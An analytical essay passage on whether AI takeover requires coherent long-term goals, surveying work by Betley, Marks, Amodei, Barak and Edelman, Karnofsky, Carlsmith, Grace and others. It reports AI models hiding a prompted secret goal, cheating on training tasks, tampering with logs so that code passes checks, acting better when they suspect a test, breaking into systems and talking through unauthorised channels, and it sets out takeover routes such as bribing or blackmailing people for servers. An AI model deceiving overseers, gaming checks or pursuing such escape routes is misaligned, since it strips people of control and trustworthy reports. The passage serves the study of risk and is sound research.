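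Some of the best evidence comes from a side effect of training. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code when given simple programming requests. The model then began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world, though the training had nothing to do with either. On the persona account, someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is probably not a nice person, and the training made the Assistant more like that person. When other researchers repeated the training with requests that openly asked for insecure code, the model did not become broadly malicious, which fits the persona account because writing insecure code on request is not a sign of bad character.

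The persona account explains these results well, but it may be incomplete. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network has aims of its own. It may be only a simulator that works out what the Assistant would probably do, or it may be more like an alien actor that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. If it is the actor, its aims could stay the same while the Assistant's changed from one conversation to the next, and we would learn little from the critics' best evidence about the goal that matters.

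### When an aim lasts only as long as a prompt

Marks and colleagues give a good example of an aim that depends on context. Someone asks Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, what makes it different from other AI assistants. The experimenters write the start of the model's private reasoning, a sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model writes the rest. The reasoning it generates identifies the goal as making paperclips and includes a plan to keep the conversation away from the subject. The model then gives an ordinary, polite answer.

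Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Anthropic's training had given the model a desire for paperclips. Paperclips are the stock example of a mad goal in writing about AI takeover, so a scheming AI character is likely to want them. During that answer, the model had something that worked like a goal, and a plan to hide it. There is no reason to think it would have had either without the sentence the experimenters wrote.

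If all of a model's aims were like this, it could still meet some of Carlsmith's conditions. It could plan, and it could care about outcomes while it was planning. But it would lack execution coherence for any plan that took more than one conversation, because Monday's paperclip schemer could not rely on Tuesday's tax adviser to continue the scheme. Takeover would also be a worse bet. Suppose the plan needs twenty more conversations, and in each there is a 90 per cent chance that the model still has the aim and carries on. The chance that it carries on through all twenty is

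0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

and that is before anyone tries to stop it. Bostrom's treacherous turn and deceptive alignment would fail too, since both need one goal to last.

The lack of a settled goal is a serious problem for the classical story only when the context changes, because the same instructions will tend to bring back the same aim. If a company runs ten thousand copies of a model with one set of instructions, they may all have much the same aim, and an agent that works on one project for a month may keep roughly one context throughout. If the chance of continuing a plan rises from 90 to 99.9 per cent per conversation, the plan has a 98 per cent chance of surviving twenty conversations. A character that cared about the distant future would also have Bostrom's reason to protect its goal, perhaps by writing it into the notes that the next session will read.

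### Many wants instead of one

Yudkowsky denies that the classical argument ever assumed a single-minded machine. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, quotes his reply to Amodei. Yudkowsky says that people described a superintelligence with one want because it was easier to explain. One that wanted several things could simply weight them and add them up, for instance as

2 × paperclips + 3 × staples + 1000 × giant mechanical clocks

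with a hundred more terms after that. More metal and energy would let it increase the total, just as they would if it wanted only paperclips. In Yudkowsky's version the terms level off at different rates, so wanting a lot of paperclips and then losing interest wouldn't help us much. The machine would spend what was left on the clocks.

Yudkowsky is right that the number of wants makes little difference. But Amodei also doubted that models are coherent, and Yudkowsky's machine weighs its wants the same way in every decision. The paperclip schemer and the tax adviser share no such weighting. Each might have a use for power, but that doesn't mean one would seek it for the other.

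Zvi argues against the critics that power is especially useful when you don't yet know what you will want. On this view, an unsettled goal is itself a reason to seek power, much as a student who hasn't chosen a career has a reason to save money. The argument works only if the system cares about satisfying its future wants, whatever they turn out to be, so it doesn't apply to a model that cares only about the current conversation.

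Zvi also argues that an AI could reach the same conclusion without judging actions by their consequences, because one that tried to be virtuous would think it good to become more powerful. That inference seems hasty, since a decent person might welcome more influence and still refuse to lie or steal for it.

He also predicts that AI will lose its psychological complexity as it becomes more capable, as he thinks people do when they get very good at something. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess" theory, which researchers have since tested, predicts nearly the opposite, that more intelligent systems tend to be less coherent. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), a blog post about artificial superintelligence (ASI) written as a dialogue with an optimist, offers an argument for Zvi's prediction. The post grants that today's language models are not ruthless, because they get their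 abilities almost entirely by imitating people, most of whom aren't ruthless either.

According to the post, the only way besides copying for an AI to do impressive things is to want some result and search for actions that bring it about. In the comments, its author imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. If they developed new sciences, they could not have done so by copying, so something in that world must have selected ideas by whether they worked. The post concludes that language models will either stay close to human knowledge, until another kind of AI overtakes them, or gain this ability to search and become ruthless by default.

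One commenter objected that people invented science by pursuing results, and their social instincts kept them from being ruthless. A model that began by imitating people might keep something like those instincts as it learned to pursue results too. The author replied that the influence of the original human writing would fade over the centuries in the box. Neither has much evidence, because nobody has run anything like that experiment. But Amodei writes that models have begun to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, so it already matters in practice how much of a humanlike character survives training for results.

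### A harmful character that lasts

Amodei keeps a weaker version of the worry. He argues that training produces many strange behaviours, for many reasons. Some will be coherent and persistent, more so as models learn to complete longer tasks, and some will be destructive. He thinks a behaviour could be coherent, persistent and destructive at once, and that we don't need to know in advance exactly how this would happen to worry about it. A model trained on a lot of stories about AI rebellion might expect that it will rebel. Another might decide that people deserve extinction for how they treat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game and wins by eliminating the other players.

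A model could also have a power-hungry personality. Amodei compares such a model to people who enjoy the idea of being evil masterminds more than what masterminds are trying to achieve. The model would not need a further goal for power to serve, so the critics' main argument would not apply to it.

Unlike a prompt, which can create a character for one conversation, training can change a model's character in every conversation. The insecure-code experiment partly showed this, since narrow training changed what the model said on unrelated subjects. A less contrived case arose during ordinary training at Anthropic. Researchers told Claude not to cheat on its tasks but left ways for it to do so. It cheated, and then behaved destructively in other ways too, as though it had decided that it was a bad person. Anthropic prevented the destructive behavior just by rewording the instructions. The new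 instructions told Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help the researchers find flaws in the training environments.

Some bad characters are easy to notice. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* mentions that, for a brief period, xAI's chatbot Grok sometimes called itself "MechaHitler". A character that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would be harder to catch. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its tests as tests. In a separate experiment, researchers altered a model's internal state to make it believe it was not being evaluated, and it behaved worse.

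So the critics' case does more to show that models are hard to predict than that takeover is unlikely. It does make one route to takeover less likely, in which a model keeps a single secret goal throughout training and waits years to act on it. It also undermines the claim that training on enough tasks will inevitably produce a power-seeker. Amodei rejects that claim, yet still thinks misalignment is a real risk. Showing that takeover is unlikely would require knowing how rarely training produces a character that is harmful, lasting, capable and good at hiding. Most strange characters would probably lack at least one of these traits. For example, a model that thought it was in a video game might well give itself away early. But good behaviour in tests is poor evidence about contexts the tests don't cover, especially when a model's aims depend heavily on context.

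## The view that people aided by short-term AI can match a long-term planner

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman accept for the sake of argument that someone will build an AI that can pursue a lasting goal for years. To take over, it would have to beat everyone else, who would have AI too. Barak and Edelman doubt it would have much of an advantage over people who use AI for shorter jobs. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on alignment at OpenAI, has kept writing about the question since.

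### The contest that matters

In the essay, an AI has a goal if trying to reach that goal is the simplest explanation of what it has done so far. A goal is short-term if it produces something people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design, software or a win at chess, and long-term if it calls for a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until someone has carried it out, such as a plan to make a company as valuable as possible over the next decade. Designing a bridge counts as short-term, even though the bridge has to stand for a long time, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it.

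The distinction between short-term and long-term AI depends more on how soon someone can check the result than on how far ahead the system's goals extend. It also doesn't divide occupations very neatly. Barak and Edelman put engineers and scientists on the short-term side and leaders on the long-term side. A reader objected below the essay that nobody could be sure the mathematician Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture was any use until Perelman turned it into a proof. Leaders don't always fit either, since many companies are run mostly for the next quarter.

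According to Barak and Edelman, AI can take control from humanity only if two hypotheses are true. The first is that there will be a powerful AI with long-term goals. The second is that in several key domains, *only* AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. They think the second is necessary because the AI would have to overpower future people, who will have short-term AI to write their code and secure their networks. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing against a firm run and staffed entirely by AI. If the all-AI firm wouldn't win easily, the second hypothesis is doubtful.

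### Why foresight might not help much

An elaborate computer model easily beats a rule of thumb at forecasting tomorrow's weather, but it can do little better than the seasonal average for a particular day six months from now. Barak and Edelman expect the same of companies and countries, whose outcomes depend on many people who are themselves hard to predict. Extra intelligence helps a lot in forecasting moderately far ahead, but beyond some point even a brilliant forecaster does no better than a simple heuristic. An AI engineer might therefore be far better than a human one, while an AI chief executive would have a much smaller advantage, if any.

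Barak and Edelman compare two ways to use AI to lead a company. An AI adviser simulates the effects of decisions and makes suggestions, but a person decides. It might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, which the board can understand and later check. An AI chief executive chooses a strategy whose individual steps show no measurable progress and which works only if the company follows it to the end. Similarly, a chess engine can sacrifice its queen because it has an answer to every possible reply, and the only full explanation may be an enormous tree of moves. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games, and they doubt that a sensible board would follow one blindly.

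Proponents of this view think that even if the best AI did plan far ahead, people might be able to extract parts of it that are just as useful but have only short-term goals. They also argue that an AI could explain a good idea to people who would never have found it themselves. Quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, but undergraduates now learn it. The argument about explanation is stronger, since there is still no convincing example of a powerful short-term system being extracted from one with long-term goals.

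The argument from unpredictability works well against elaborate plans that fail if one forecast is wrong, but less well against planning in general. A farmer can't know which week will be dry next summer, but can still dig a reservoir. Money, computing power and allies are useful in most futures, so an AI could collect them without knowing which future it will get. Critics of the essay also pointed out that wealth and technology have kept growing for a long time, whereas the weather returns to its average.

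Suppose one organisation makes slightly better decisions than its rivals, and so grows 2 per cent faster every week. After three years its size relative to theirs has multiplied by

1.02¹⁵⁶ ≈ 22

although it never looked more than a week ahead. Barak and Edelman have an answer to this, which is that the rivals can use short-term AI to improve their weekly decisions too. If so, the winner will be whoever has better short-term AI, or more of it, and deep strategy won't matter much either way.

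### The Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman also cite data from Dal Bó and colleagues on the cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Most of their figures are below, with earnings in thousands of Swedish kronor a year.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
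| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

Leaders earn more than doctors but score lower on cognitive tests. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers, about 3 standard deviations above the mean, but leaders' scores are not that high.

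These data support only weak conclusions about AI. The heads of large firms score almost the same as lawyers, and among chief executives both scores and pay rise with the size of the firm. Medical schools select students by their exam results, which voters don't use to choose a mayor. Becoming a chief executive also takes luck, contacts and ambition, and each of these requirements lowers the average test score of the people who succeed.

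A toy model shows how little follows from the executives' test scores. Suppose success depends partly on tested ability and partly on everything else, the two are independent and normally distributed, and the heads of large firms are 3 standard deviations above average in success. Their average ability, 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, then implies a modest correlation of about 0.85 / 3 ≈ 0.28 between ability and success. An AI 10 standard deviations above average in ability and average in everything else would be 0.28 × 10 = 2.8 standard deviations above average in success, nearly level with those executives, if the same relationship held that far out. Nobody knows whether it would, and we can't find out from tests of Swedish recruits.

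### Services in place of agents

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, had proposed a similar division of labour in 2019. In *Reframing Superintelligence* he argued that AI could become superhuman at practically every task, including AI research, as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded job with limited time and resources. One service might propose plans, another might criticise them, and people would choose. People could then get superintelligent help without building a single agent with goals of its own, although they could still build one. Drexler's proposal is mainly about what people could build, so it supports Barak and Edelman only if services could also compete with agents.

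*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction is close to Barak and Edelman's argument about foresight, but it is easier to test because forecasts can be scored. However, an AI could be worse than people at forecasting and still be much better at finding flaws in software.

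### Winning without foresight

Bostrom lists hacking, technology research and economic productivity among the powers that a superintelligence might have. Barak and Edelman reply that these are jobs for engineers and scientists, not for leaders. That is true of a company, but a takeover might not need a leader with unusual vision. If an AI could break into any network, it wouldn't have to out-plan the people who rely on those networks. If long plans gave it no advantage, a clever AI would choose a short plan that used the skills in which it was ahead. The unpredictability of the distant future would then do little to protect its opponents.

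Barak and Edelman's best answer is that the defenders would have these skills too. Short-term AI might, for example, help people write software that is provably secure against whole classes of attack, which would also protect them from human criminals. Barak and Edelman also expect limits on computing power to restrict how far an AI could improve itself by rewriting its own code. These answers don't depend on anyone's foresight, but they do require the defenders' AI to be comparable to the attacker's and to do what the defenders want.

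The second requirement is harder to meet. Replies to the essay noted that people would come to depend on AI to contain other AI, and that a defending system with bad goals might side with the AI it was meant to contain. Even a system with good goals needs a clear task. It is easy to check whether a system has found a flaw in a program, but hard to check whether it has made sure nobody can release a dangerous virus. A long-term AI might direct its own short-term skills more easily than people can get a separate AI to understand what they want.

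Barak and Edelman doubt that AI will be very good at manipulating people. They argue that cleverness is little help in getting a bone from a dog or a toy from a child. But a person is still much better at getting the bone than another dog would be, because a person can think of offering a sausage. Persuasion also looks like a short-term skill by the essay's own definition, since one can often tell at the end of a conversation whether it worked. Training should therefore be able to improve it.

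Barak and Edelman take the second hypothesis to mean that long-term AIs would completely dominate the others, which may also be too large a gap to require. Even if long-term AIs had only an advantage equivalent to a 50 per cent increase in computing power, nearly every company might switch to them, leaving few people relying on short-term AI alone. People may trust a human chief executive with AI advisers more than an AI, an advantage that test scores don't measure. But an AI could try to gain this advantage by working through a human front.

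### How checking results could lengthen a goal

A commenter on the essay agreed that AI would probably be comparatively better at short, well-defined jobs, but described how a company that wanted only a short-term worker could end up with something else.

Suppose a company trains an AI to write code. It could have people read the code and judge the reasons the AI gives, or run the code and see what users say in the first hour. The second method usually gives better information, so competition pushes companies to use it. But it rewards code that looks successful after an hour, including code that hides error reports or alters logs. When the company later discovers the tampering, it labels those cases as bad behaviour and trains the AI on them.

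The AI might learn never to tamper with the evidence, or it might learn only to avoid tampering that the company will eventually discover. In the second case, it has a reason to care about what happens well after the first hour. Selection could have the same effect. If 95 per cent of a company's AIs have short-term goals and cheat whenever they can, while 5 per cent have long-term goals and behave well for now, punishing the cheats leaves the 5 per cent. The commenter guessed, "wildly", that there was a 40 per cent chance that tampering would become a significant problem under roughly the methods of 2022.

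A defender of the essay answered that this would require companies to ignore a known problem, and that hiding tampering almost perfectly is very difficult even for a superhuman AI. An AI that falsifies its results is like a dishonest accountant, so its employer has a strong reason to stop it. The critics replied that the easiest remedy is to train away any misconduct the company discovers, and that this solves the employer's immediate problem whether or not it makes the AI honest. This seems right about the incentives, but it doesn't show that training would usually produce the bad result. The new goal would also extend only as far into the future as the company's investigations do, though that could be far enough if they continued for years.

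The same commenter also raised deceptive alignment. Neither mechanism requires the AI to be better than people at long-range planning. The AI only has to care about later events and use its short-term skills to stop people from correcting it.

### What has changed since 2022

Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had worked in games and other simple settings but had had very limited success elsewhere. That is no longer true, since developers now use it to train agents on long software tasks. The essay gave a good reason for expecting trouble. If each step carries a chance q of a fatal mistake, an attempt of H steps earns a reward with probability

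(1 − q)ᴴ

If q, the chance of a fatal mistake at each step, is 1 per cent and H, the number of steps, is 1,000, only about one attempt in 23,000 succeeds, so training has almost no successes to reinforce. If q falls to 0.1 per cent, 37 per cent of attempts succeed. Models that have already learned a great deal from text make fewer fatal mistakes, so as they improved, successes became too rare to train on only in longer tasks.

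The essay also predicted that powerful AIs would learn most of what they know from short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word. A worker who reads ten pages a day takes in about 2 million tokens, or fragments of words, in a year. A trillion tokens of training data is as much as that worker would read in half a million years (the essay gives 5 million, apparently a slip). This prediction has held up better. Even today's long tasks usually end in a result that a program can check, which makes them short-term by the essay's definition. Developers also can't run a company for ten years thousands of times to see which strategy is best.

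Another of its arguments is now less secure. An AI programmer that writes both code and the tests for later code could write a faulty test today, accept a low score for it, and get easy high scores afterwards. Barak and Edelman thought this worry was unfounded because training rewards each task separately. They noted that GPT-3 doesn't fill the page with "blah", even though every further "blah" would be easy to predict after ten or so repetitions, because it learned to predict each next word of human writing, not to make its own writing predictable. That reasoning still works when every task has its own score, but it fails if one score covers a long run in which the agent writes the tests and then the code, because training can then reward giving something up early for a later gain.

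Barak now accepts that AI can handle long tasks. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he discusses an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. A summary of its reasoning took up 125 pages, and he writes that the model clearly "can conceive and execute long-term plans". Mathematicians can check a refutation without waiting ten years, so this was still a short-term goal in the essay's terms. The result is strong evidence against the idea that AI can only do small jobs, but it is little evidence of how an AI would run a company.

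In comments that appear to be his own under *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, his 2025 post on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Barak expects AI's tasks to lengthen from minutes to months and its role to grow from intern to manager of other AIs. He grants that once AI is deep in the world's infrastructure, it could do unlimited damage, quite possibly including extinction, if all the models suddenly turned malicious at once. But he doubts this could happen without a series of smaller failures first.

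Barak now relies more on how models fail than on limits to their planning. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he describes "bounded misalignment", in which a model that fails at a task still does something related to it. The model might satisfy the letter of an instruction or break an obvious rule to succeed, but it doesn't secretly work toward an unrelated goal. If so, people can use one model to monitor another, even a weaker one, without the two conspiring to pursue some third aim. He says he hasn't defined the idea precisely or shown that it will stay true.

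Barak published this on 13 July 2026, shortly before the public learned that OpenAI's models had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models had also communicated through unauthorised channels. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, interprets the attack as an overeager attempt to solve the cybersecurity problem the AI had been given. On that reading, the attack fits bounded misalignment well and shows how much damage is possible without any long-term goal. The unauthorised communication is more of a problem for Barak's view, because it makes cooperation between models a more realistic worry. It doesn't refute him, since agents taking part in the same kind of test have more in common than an agent and its monitor do.

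### Whether people would use the help

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak had already offered a defence that doesn't need the distinction between short-term and long-term AI. He argues that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea's present arsenal might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor pariah. He divides computing power into what attackers use, what defenders use, and what goes to neutral, profit-driven work. He thinks people can keep order much as they do now if defenders have sufficiently more computing power than attackers.

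The neutral share of computing power is a problem for this argument. Computing power used to write advertisements doesn't defend anyone until somebody redirects it, and a fast attack might not leave time for that. Barak cited the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence that governments can mobilise quickly. By March 2026 he was gloomier. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he wrote that he saw no very significant scheming or collusion among models, but that society was not ready for AI and showed no signs of getting ready.

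Better tools don't remove this difficulty. Barak notes that many hospitals and city halls can't afford full-time security staff to install updates and watch their networks. AI agents could do that work cheaply at any hour, but someone at the hospital still has to set them up.

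## The view that an AI need only outdo human institutions

Some people who worry about AI takeover think an AI would have to be more capable and better organised than human institutions to succeed, but might still be a long way from a coherent long-horizon optimizer. The governments, companies and armies it would face react slowly, compete with one another and often can't agree internally on what they want. Similarly, an attacker doesn't have to be a genius to break into the computers of a hospital that is years behind on its security updates.

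The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks human disunity is a large part of the problem. Bengio (2024) argues that if people could coordinate perfectly, they wouldn't strictly need to know how to control advanced AI, because they could all agree not to run experiments that might produce an AI nobody controls. But there are billions of people, divided among many countries and companies.

### Numbers instead of genius

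Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity. He imagines a system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training it takes far more computing power than running it, so its developer could use the same computers to run a huge number of copies. He adapts his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra: 10³⁰ operations to train the system, and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run one copy. The training computers could therefore run it for

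10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

or 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers.

The result depends on the ratio of two very uncertain quantities. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing power, perhaps because it had to reason at length before acting, there would be only 3 million copies. They would still outnumber the US armed forces but would no longer be comparable in number to humanity.

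Karnofsky agrees that people could make a takeover harder by trying to switch the servers off. The AIs would need somewhere safe to run, which he calls an "AI headquarters". They might bribe or blackmail people into renting buildings and servers for them, so that the site would officially be human property. Or they might exploit security holes to make a company think they were earning it money while they worked on something else. Once a headquarters had enough weapons and human allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. He doesn't think keeping AI scarce would solve the problem either, because there would then be a lot of computing power for sale, and a single escaped AI could rent some and copy itself.

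Karnofsky doesn't try to explain here why AIs would attack. He asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity. That is a fair assumption if he only wants to show that such an attack could succeed. In his scenario, large numbers of AIs make up for a lack of genius, but the AIs still need a shared purpose. Most of them behave well until they see a chance to act together, so they need an aim that lasts through the wait and some way to coordinate.

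Grace thinks the outcome probably depends both on the total amount of AI labour and on how much of it goes toward taking power. If one in a thousand of the 300 million copies wanted a takeover, those 300,000 conspirators would have to hide from people and from the other 299.7 million copies, some of which would presumably be looking for them.

### Less than a decisive advantage

Bostrom's planner waits until it has a decisive strategic advantage. Kaj Sotala proposed a lower threshold that he calls a major strategic advantage, enough of a lead to threaten human society with a catastrophe that kills at least ten million people. An AI that was good enough at biological warfare, for example, could have this lead without being superhuman at everything. An AI that destroyed itself while wiping out civilisation would also meet the threshold without ever controlling anything, so meeting it does not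 amount to takeover. A catastrophe could still make takeover easier by leaving institutions too disrupted to stop the next AI.

Sotala also gives a reason why an AI might not wait. Suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of success today and would have a 50 per cent chance next year, but there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival AI will act first and spoil the opportunity. If it waits, its overall chance is

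0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

so it does better to act now. Competition could therefore lead an AI with little patience to attempt a takeover, or at least to grab enough power to protect itself from its rivals. However, an AI that was reasonably happy with its peaceful options would have no reason to gamble on a 10 per cent chance, and a failed attempt would warn everyone else.

Carlsmith describes a condition he calls global vulnerability, in which people stay in control only if AIs don't seek power or people manage to block them. This doesn't require any one AI to have a lead. He thinks AI development is heading toward it, largely because people will probably rely on AIs to restrain other AIs. Guarding a superintelligence would take a lot of work nearly as good as its own, and the AIs doing that work might be dangerous too.

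These AIs could escape human control without conspiring. Suppose one company's best model goes rogue, people ask another company's model to help stop it, and the second model stops taking instructions for unrelated reasons. This takes less coordination than Karnofsky's scenario, but it requires several failures at about the same time. Three models that each had a 10 per cent chance of going rogue would all do so 0.1 per cent of the time if the chances were independent, but 10 per cent of the time if they were copies of one model and always failed together. Carlsmith expects copies of a model to be very similar in whether they go rogue, and models from companies with notably different training methods to be less similar.

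AI systems that care only about their current task could also do a lot of the guarding against takeover, much as Barak and Edelman hoped. Carlsmith points out that looking for backdoors in code, or judging whether a proposed action is suspicious, doesn't seem to require a long motivational horizon. A critic who thinks that trained models have no lasting goals can accept that humanity will be globally vulnerable, because vulnerability does not imply that AIs will try to exploit it.

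### How reliable a plan has to be

Suppose a takeover plan has 100 steps and the AI gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. If any mistake ruins the plan, it succeeds with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Now suppose the AI catches and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes. Only one step in a thousand then goes wrong for good, and the plan succeeds with probability

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

The AI makes mistakes as often as before, but a plan that would usually have failed now usually works. This is how most people get through long projects, and it is why a few silly errors are weak evidence that a system can't carry out a plan.

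Some mistakes are harder to repair because they alert someone. An AI can redo a calculation, but it can't take back a bribe it has offered to an honest official. Let s be the share of mistakes that expose the plan, and suppose that exposure always ends it. If the AI still repairs nine in ten of the rest, each step ruins the plan with probability

0.01 × (s + 0.1 × (1 − s))

The chance that the whole plan succeeds is then as follows.

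| Share of mistakes that expose the plan | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% |
| One in five | 76% | 6% |
| Half | 58% | 0.4% |
| All | 37% | 0.004% |

An AI with this error rate could be quite dangerous if it needed only a short plan, but it would be very unlikely to succeed with a long one that people could easily detect. To do as well on 1,000 steps as on 100, it would have to make about a tenth as many mistakes per step.

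The share s also depends on the AI's opponents, since a mistake exposes the plan only if someone notices it and acts. Suppose half the mistakes leave visible traces, but people follow up on only two in five of those. Then s falls from a half to a fifth, and the AI's chance of completing a 100-step plan rises from 58 to 76 per cent. Halving the AI's error rate would raise its chance by about as much. This dependence on opponents is the best reason to compare an AI's consistency with that of the institutions it would have to beat.

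The example generously treats mistakes as independent, but a model that checks a copy's work may share its blind spots and miss the same errors. It also assumes that the AI still wants the plan to succeed. If a change of context makes the AI lose interest at step 40, the plan may end there even though nothing has exposed it. So the plan needs a lasting aim and moderate execution coherence, but not preference coherence.

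### Corporations and states

If powerful agents can take over without being very coherent, one might ask why none has done so already. The computer scientist Kuipers (2012) wrote that corporations are artificial intelligent agents we already share the world with, and he thought the risk of a robot takeover was very small. The comparison has since become popular. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, explains in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* that some people take it to mean corporations are themselves a threat and need much tighter control.

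Grace tests the takeover argument by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". In this version, corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Maximising revenue is a useful goal for a while, but a corporation that pursued it with enough power would do great harm. Corporations can also do far more than any individual, so they should gradually gain power until they control the future. Corporations do seek power and cause harm, but few people expect them to end the world. Grace concludes that the argument must be missing something that distinguishes AI from corporations. Perhaps corporations are safe because they consist of people, aren't smart enough, or aren't coherent enough.

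If corporations are safe because they are incoherent, incoherent AIs might be safe for the same reason. That would be a serious problem for the view that an AI only has to outdo human institutions.

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, gives the fullest reply. A corporation can put 10,000 people on a problem, but it can't make them think faster. This works well for designing an airliner, which many people can do in parallel, but badly for a game like Go. In 2010 a company the size of Microsoft probably couldn't have played Go much better than its best player. The article argues that corporate strategy is more like Go, and that corporations usually make worse strategic decisions than their smartest employee would.

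Corporations also face rivals of the same size, as well as governments and trading partners whose staff think just as fast. A corporation's own staff have other interests, so an executive may turn down a profitable crime because she would go to prison for it. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the people who took the greatest risks would get only part of the benefit. By contrast, Arbital's AI could think much faster than people and make more copies of itself as it got more computers, and the copies would cooperate perfectly.

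AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* reaches a similar conclusion. It places corporations closest to what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, but notes that he reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any existing human group.

Someone who thinks takeover doesn't require an ideal agent can use only part of this reply, because Arbital compares corporations with a paperclip maximiser, which is nearly an ideal agent. Even a rather inconsistent model can run faster than a person, and its owner can copy it, which no company can do with its best engineer. But its copies might not cooperate perfectly. If a model's aims depend on its instructions, a million copies with different instructions might be as divided as the staff of a large company, or more so.

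I think the best part of the reply, which doesn't assume an ideal agent, is that corporations need people to do almost everything. A board that wanted to do something monstrous would need thousands of employees to go along with it, and they and their families would have to live in the resulting world. An organisation made up entirely of AIs wouldn't have this safeguard, however muddled its goals were. The history of corporations is therefore decent evidence that goals and a lot of money aren't enough for takeover, but it is much weaker evidence about organisations that can do without people.

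*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that anyone drawing lessons from corporations should also consider governments, because they are the most powerful human organisations. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them many times. Some have seized great power and brought disaster on huge numbers of people. Corporations may seem less dangerous partly because governments would never let them own nuclear weapons. But no government has ever ruled everyone, and none seems to last forever. The author thinks it plausible, though not probable, that new technology could change this, and finds it unclear whether the record of governments supports the argument for AI risk.

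States have done enormous damage even though they often contradict themselves and reverse their policies, so an organisation doesn't need to be very coherent to do such damage. Their record doesn't show that such an organisation can gain permanent control over everyone. Neither does the record of the conquistadors and coup leaders who took over whole countries with small forces, since none of them took over the world.

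### What people have on their side

People have advantages over AIs even if their institutions are slow and divided. Grace notes that intelligence is one source of power, along with money, allies, social standing and a reputation for being trustworthy. Elephants, for example, are much cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. She imagines a future in which AIs own no property, can't vote and don't get paid. They are very persuasive, and some people are tempted to hand them power, but they mostly fail to get it because everyone knows they are psychopaths who want power for pointless ends.

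The law would hinder an AI even if nobody suspected it. If it can't own a building, it has to find a person who will own one for it, and that person can confess or keep the building. Karnofsky replies that AIs could sign some contracts digitally or impersonate customers, since nobody has to turn up in person to rent a server. That would help an AI get servers more than factories. Every human accomplice also adds steps at which a mistake could expose the plan.

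People also physically control the things AI depends on. They run the power stations, repair the cooling systems and have physical access to the servers. An AI that got rid of them too early would soon stop working. Karnofsky replies that people will give up much of this control because it will be profitable to let AIs operate robots, vehicles and perhaps weapons. He may be right, and if so, this advantage could shrink every year.

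The world's roughly eight billion people could also help, but only if enough of them act in time. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, such as AIs getting caught stealing or exploiting security holes, but doubts these would stop the world from using AI. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from grumbling to fighting very quickly once they think they can win.

Human disunity has one advantage, which is that humanity has no single government for an AI to capture. Suppose an AI had to neutralise ten separate centres of power and had a 90 per cent chance with each. If the chances were independent, it would succeed against all ten with probability

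0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

The divisions that make it hard for people to agree on a response also make it hard to defeat them all at once. But this protection works only if the ten fail independently. If they all relied on copies of the same AI for defence, one flaw could disable all of them, and the attacking AI's chance of defeating them could again be close to 90 per cent.

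## The view that the long-term goal need not be in the AI

A general who wants to rule his country for life already has a long-term goal and may have spent twenty years working toward it, but he usually lacks enough people who will help him. If AI could do those people's jobs, he could seize power even if the AI had no goal beyond finishing its current task. People might also lose control without anyone trying to take it, if companies and governments kept handing decisions to AI until they could no longer take them back. Either could happen even if trained models have no settled goals of their own.

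### Replacing the people a coup needs

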